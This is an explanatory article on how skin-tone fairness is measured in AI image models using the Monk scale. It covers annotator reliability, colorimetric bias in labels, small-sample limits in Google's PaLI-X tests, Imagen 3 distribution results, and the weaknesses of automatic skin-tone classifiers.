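The comparison depends on accurate labels. Schumann and colleagues tested whether people can apply the scale consistently to photographs. They first built a reference set called Monk Skin Tone Examples (MST-E), with 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover all ten shades. Each person posed in good and bad light within four hours, so that tanning wouldn't change their skin tone between shots. Monk chose the picture that best represented each person's skin and approved the shade assigned to it. Other teams may use the set to train annotators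 or evaluate models, but not to train models.

The researchers recruited five photographers in India and five in the United States. They chose photographers over dermatologists because, in a pilot, the dermatologists tended to guess at the skin under people's clothes, while the photographers judged what was in the picture and corrected for the light. The median label from the photographers in India was within one shade of Monk's for 88.9 percent of images, compared with 83.4 percent for those in the United States.

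Crowd workers without special expertise did about as well after training. Five workers in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) rated each image. Their pooled median rating was within one shade of Monk's rating for 18 of the 19 people, and differed from it by an average of 0.78 of a shade in good and bad light.

The crowd workers in each country also agreed closely with one another. The study measured this with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in labels that comes from real differences between the people photographed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Values in the five countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across all the images of each person, and from 0.82 to 0.95 on a badly lit set. Agreement was about as high, at 0.875 to 0.91, for 86,809 faces from Open Images, a public collection of everyday photographs.

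Labels still varied with the annotators' location. The photographers in India placed one person at shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. That example is weak evidence, because the two groups differed significantly on only three of about 36 images, and chance would produce about two such differences. The crowd workers' labels are better evidence, because they differed significantly between regions in both the reference set and Open Images.

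Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten annotators per image instead of the usual three, with two in each of at least five regions. Five annotators may be enough for well-lit images. They also suggest hiring annotators in the region where people will use the product, though they say this needs more study.

A tolerance of one shade is wide on a ten-shade scale. Monk might place a person with a consensus label of 8 at 7 or 9, so a small gap in error rates between neighboring shades may not reflect a real difference in model performance. Comparing error rates between groups of shades is safer.

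### The colorimetric criticism

Agreement with Monk shows that annotators can learn his scale, but not that their labels match people's actual skin color. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) checked labels against readings from a colorimeter, a handheld sensor that measures skin color under its own standard light. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the work.

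In one experiment, about 1,750 volunteers picked the shade closest to their own skin. The swatches matched measured skin poorly for shades 1 to 5, the light end of the scale, and better for the darker shades. In another, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight volunteers, half of them Black and half white. Raters using the Monk scale labeled the white volunteers about 2.1 shades lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin lightness, and this pattern held for raters of every race.

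That finding is a problem for Google's advice on annotators, because pooling labels from five regions can cancel out errors that differ between regions but not an error that nearly everyone shares. Cook and colleagues found the bias even when about 250 people of varied races rated each image.

The bias also blurs the distinction between race and skin tone that Monk wanted to draw. Suppose annotators put a Black woman at shade 6 and a white woman with equally dark skin at shade 4. Comparing error rates at those two shades then partly means comparing races. An engineer might blame the skin's reflectance for errors caused by a shortage of Black faces in the training data.

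Eight faces are a small sample for an exact figure, and Cook and colleagues were proposing their own scale, with ten shades evenly spaced in lightness. Switching to that scale wouldn't solve the problem, because raters using it showed a gap of 2.2 shades. That gap is still large, though it represents a smaller difference in lightness because the scale's steps are finer.

In 2023, Schumann and colleagues treated the swatches as an illustrative reference and wanted labels that reflect how people perceive one another, because perceived skin tone affects how people treat one another. This is a good reason to use perceived skin tone when counting who appears in search results. It is less convincing for testing a face detector, whose errors may depend on how much light the skin reflects.

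### Too few dark-skinned people in a test

Even perfect labels are little use if a test includes hardly anyone with very dark skin. In 2023, Google researchers tested PaLI-X, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They showed it photographs of one person each, asked whether there was a person in the image, and counted its wrong answers by Monk shade. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the 95 percent upper bound, which is roughly the highest true error rate consistent with the results.

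| Monk shade | Images | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,008 | 0.47% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 54 | 0% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 49 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 6 | 0% | 39% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 95% |

The researchers concluded that PaLI-X kept a low error rate across all subgroups, but six correct answers are too few to support that conclusion for shade 9. A model with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)⁶ chance of answering all six questions correctly. If *p* is 39 percent, that chance is still about 5 percent, so a model that failed on more than a third of such images could plausibly have passed.

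Pooling shades 7 to 10 gives 110 images with no errors and lowers the upper bound on the error rate to about 2.7 percent. But 103 of those images are at shades 7 and 8, so the pooled result mostly reflects those two shades. Google would have needed about 300 images at shade 9, with no errors, to lower the bound for that shade to 1 percent.

PaLI-X had its highest error rate at shade 4, where it got 1.53 percent of 522 images wrong, so the results don't suggest that it failed on darker skin. But the task was easy, since a model can often recognize a person from clothes or posture, and success at it doesn't show that a face detector would do as well.

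### What Google measured in Imagen 3

An image generator needs a different kind of test because a request for "a doctor" has no single correct skin tone. Testers generate many pictures and count how many people of each skin tone appear. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on the image generator of that name, compares the model with its predecessor, Imagen 2. The report sorts people into four groups of Monk shades: 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10.

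A team separate from the model's developers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. The developers ran their own test with general prompts for images of people and used classifiers to estimate perceived skin tone, age and gender. Google doesn't say whether people or software sorted the profession images.

| Monk shades | Professions, Imagen 2 | Professions, Imagen 3 | General prompts, Imagen 2 | General prompts, Imagen 3 |
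|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 71% | 59% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| 4–6 | 24% | 27% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| 7–8 | 5% | 13% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Imagen 3's images varied more in skin tone than Imagen 2's, mainly because the share at shades 7 and 8 at least doubled in both tests. People with the darkest skin were still almost absent. In the profession test, they appeared in 0.3 percent of the 14,000 images, which is about 42 images, or roughly one for every three professions.

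Totals like these can look balanced even when a model stereotypes people, for example by giving every doctor light skin and every cab driver dark skin. Google therefore also counted prompts with homogeneous outputs, where all the generated images fell into a single group. For skin tone, the share of such prompts fell from 25.89 percent with Imagen 2 to 19.66 percent with Imagen 3.

This measure detects only complete uniformity, so ninety-nine light-skinned doctors and one dark-skinned doctor would count as varied. The result also depends on how many images Google generated per prompt, which the report doesn't give. If each image independently had a 64 percent chance of showing shades 1–3, all the images for a prompt would fall in that group about 17 percent of the time with four images, but about 3 percent with eight.

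### What distribution would count as fair

Google doesn't give a target distribution of skin tones in the Imagen 3 report. It says it wants outputs to vary within the limits of the prompt and to reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". By that standard, a shift away from light skin is progress, but it's unclear how large a shift would be enough.

An even spread across the ten shades would put 30 percent of people in each of the two lighter groups and 20 percent in each of the two darker ones. Imagen 3's results for professions are far from even, especially at shades 9 and 10. As with image search, an even spread is only one possible target, and the ten shades aren't equally common among people. Another is to match the skin tones of people who work in each profession, but that would reproduce any discrimination in hiring.

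The right mix of people also depends on the prompt. Pictures of a particular historical group shouldn't have the same mix as pictures of "a nurse". Google separately checked for images that didn't fit a group named or implied in the prompt, and reported that Imagen 3's images matched what users would expect.

### Newer models and an outside test

Google repeated the profession test for its video generator Veo 3, with 16 videos for each of the 140 professions. In its *Veo* report, Google acknowledges that the model "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when the prompt doesn't specify race. The report gives no percentages, so readers can't compare Veo 3 with Imagen 3.

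The company's model cards, which are short public summaries of how it built and tested a model, are even less informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) and the May version of *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video model, don't mention skin tone or the Monk scale. The three image cards report scores for tasks such as editing doodles and making infographics, and refer readers to the cards for the underlying Gemini models for more on ethics and safety. Google may still test for skin tone, since all four cards mention broader safety evaluations without listing every measure. But the cards don't show whether people with dark skin appear more often in the newer models' output than they did in Imagen 3's pictures.

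In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026), an outside researcher, used the scale to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, known as Nano Banana. Balestri generated 1,600 images with the model from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". A race classifier labeled 95.9 percent of the people white and none of them Black.

Balestri's software isolated the skin on each face, found its main color and chose the nearest Monk shade. The average ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1, depending on the prompt, which seems rather dark for people the other classifier labeled almost entirely white. Balestri attributes this partly to makeup. About 94 percent of the people appeared to be women, and the model often gave women blush or other warm-toned makeup, which the software measured as skin. An average near the middle of the scale therefore doesn't show that the model represents people evenly.

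These results may not apply to Google's current image generator. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Nano Banana 2.1 with a date of October 6, 2026, and *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google's image tool Pics began using it in November.

### How automatic classifiers bunch images together

Software that picks the nearest Monk color can put a wide range of people into one shade, because the shades are unevenly spaced and the lightest ones are paler than most measured skin. On a lightness scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, shade 5 is about 78, shade 6 is 55, shade 7 is 43 and shade 8 is 31, based on the published color codes. Cook and colleagues measured volunteers whose skin ranged from about 30 to 70. Software that matched those readings by lightness alone would use only shades 5 to 8, and would assign shade 6 to everyone between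 about 49 and 66.

*GLEaN* (2026), a study of bias in text-to-image models, may show this bunching. For each label in a list, it automatically estimated a Monk shade from part of the face. Of the 23 labels from "activist" to "leader", ten got shade 6, including "judge", "banker" and "lawyer", and none got a shade lighter than 5. The generated faces may have been that dark, but a nearest-color method would give similar results for many lighter faces.

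Lighting also makes skin tone harder to measure from photos. Cook and colleagues found that the measured lightness of faces differed by about 23 points between two cameras, while people's ratings changed by the equivalent of only 5 to 6 points. People partly correct for a dark photograph, but software that reads the pixels directly doesn't, so it may give the same person different shades in different pictures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) plots each image's measured skin color in a continuous color space instead of forcing it into one of ten groups, but a badly lit face can still give a misleading color.

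A classifier trained on human labels can learn to allow for lighting, but it can also learn to favor common shades. Shade 3 made up 63 percent of the PaLI-X test images, so a classifier that always answered "3" would be right 63 percent of the time on that set. A real classifier uses the image, but when its prediction is uncertain, it may favor the most common shade in its training data. It would also learn any racial bias in the annotators' labels.

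Schumann and colleagues point out that most automatic methods must detect a face before they can classify its skin. People whose faces aren't detected therefore get no skin-tone label. If the detector misses dark-skinned faces more often, those faces are left out of the test, and it underestimates the bias.

Such errors matter most where the counts are small. Classifiers put 1.6 percent of the people Imagen 3 generated from general prompts at shades 9 and 10. If they wrongly put just 1 percent of everyone else in those shades, more than half of the people counted there would be misclassified. If they tended to label very dark faces as shade 8, the true share would be higher than 1.6 percent. Google didn't publish the classifiers' accuracy by shade, which it could have estimated by having a varied group of annotators label a sample of the same images.
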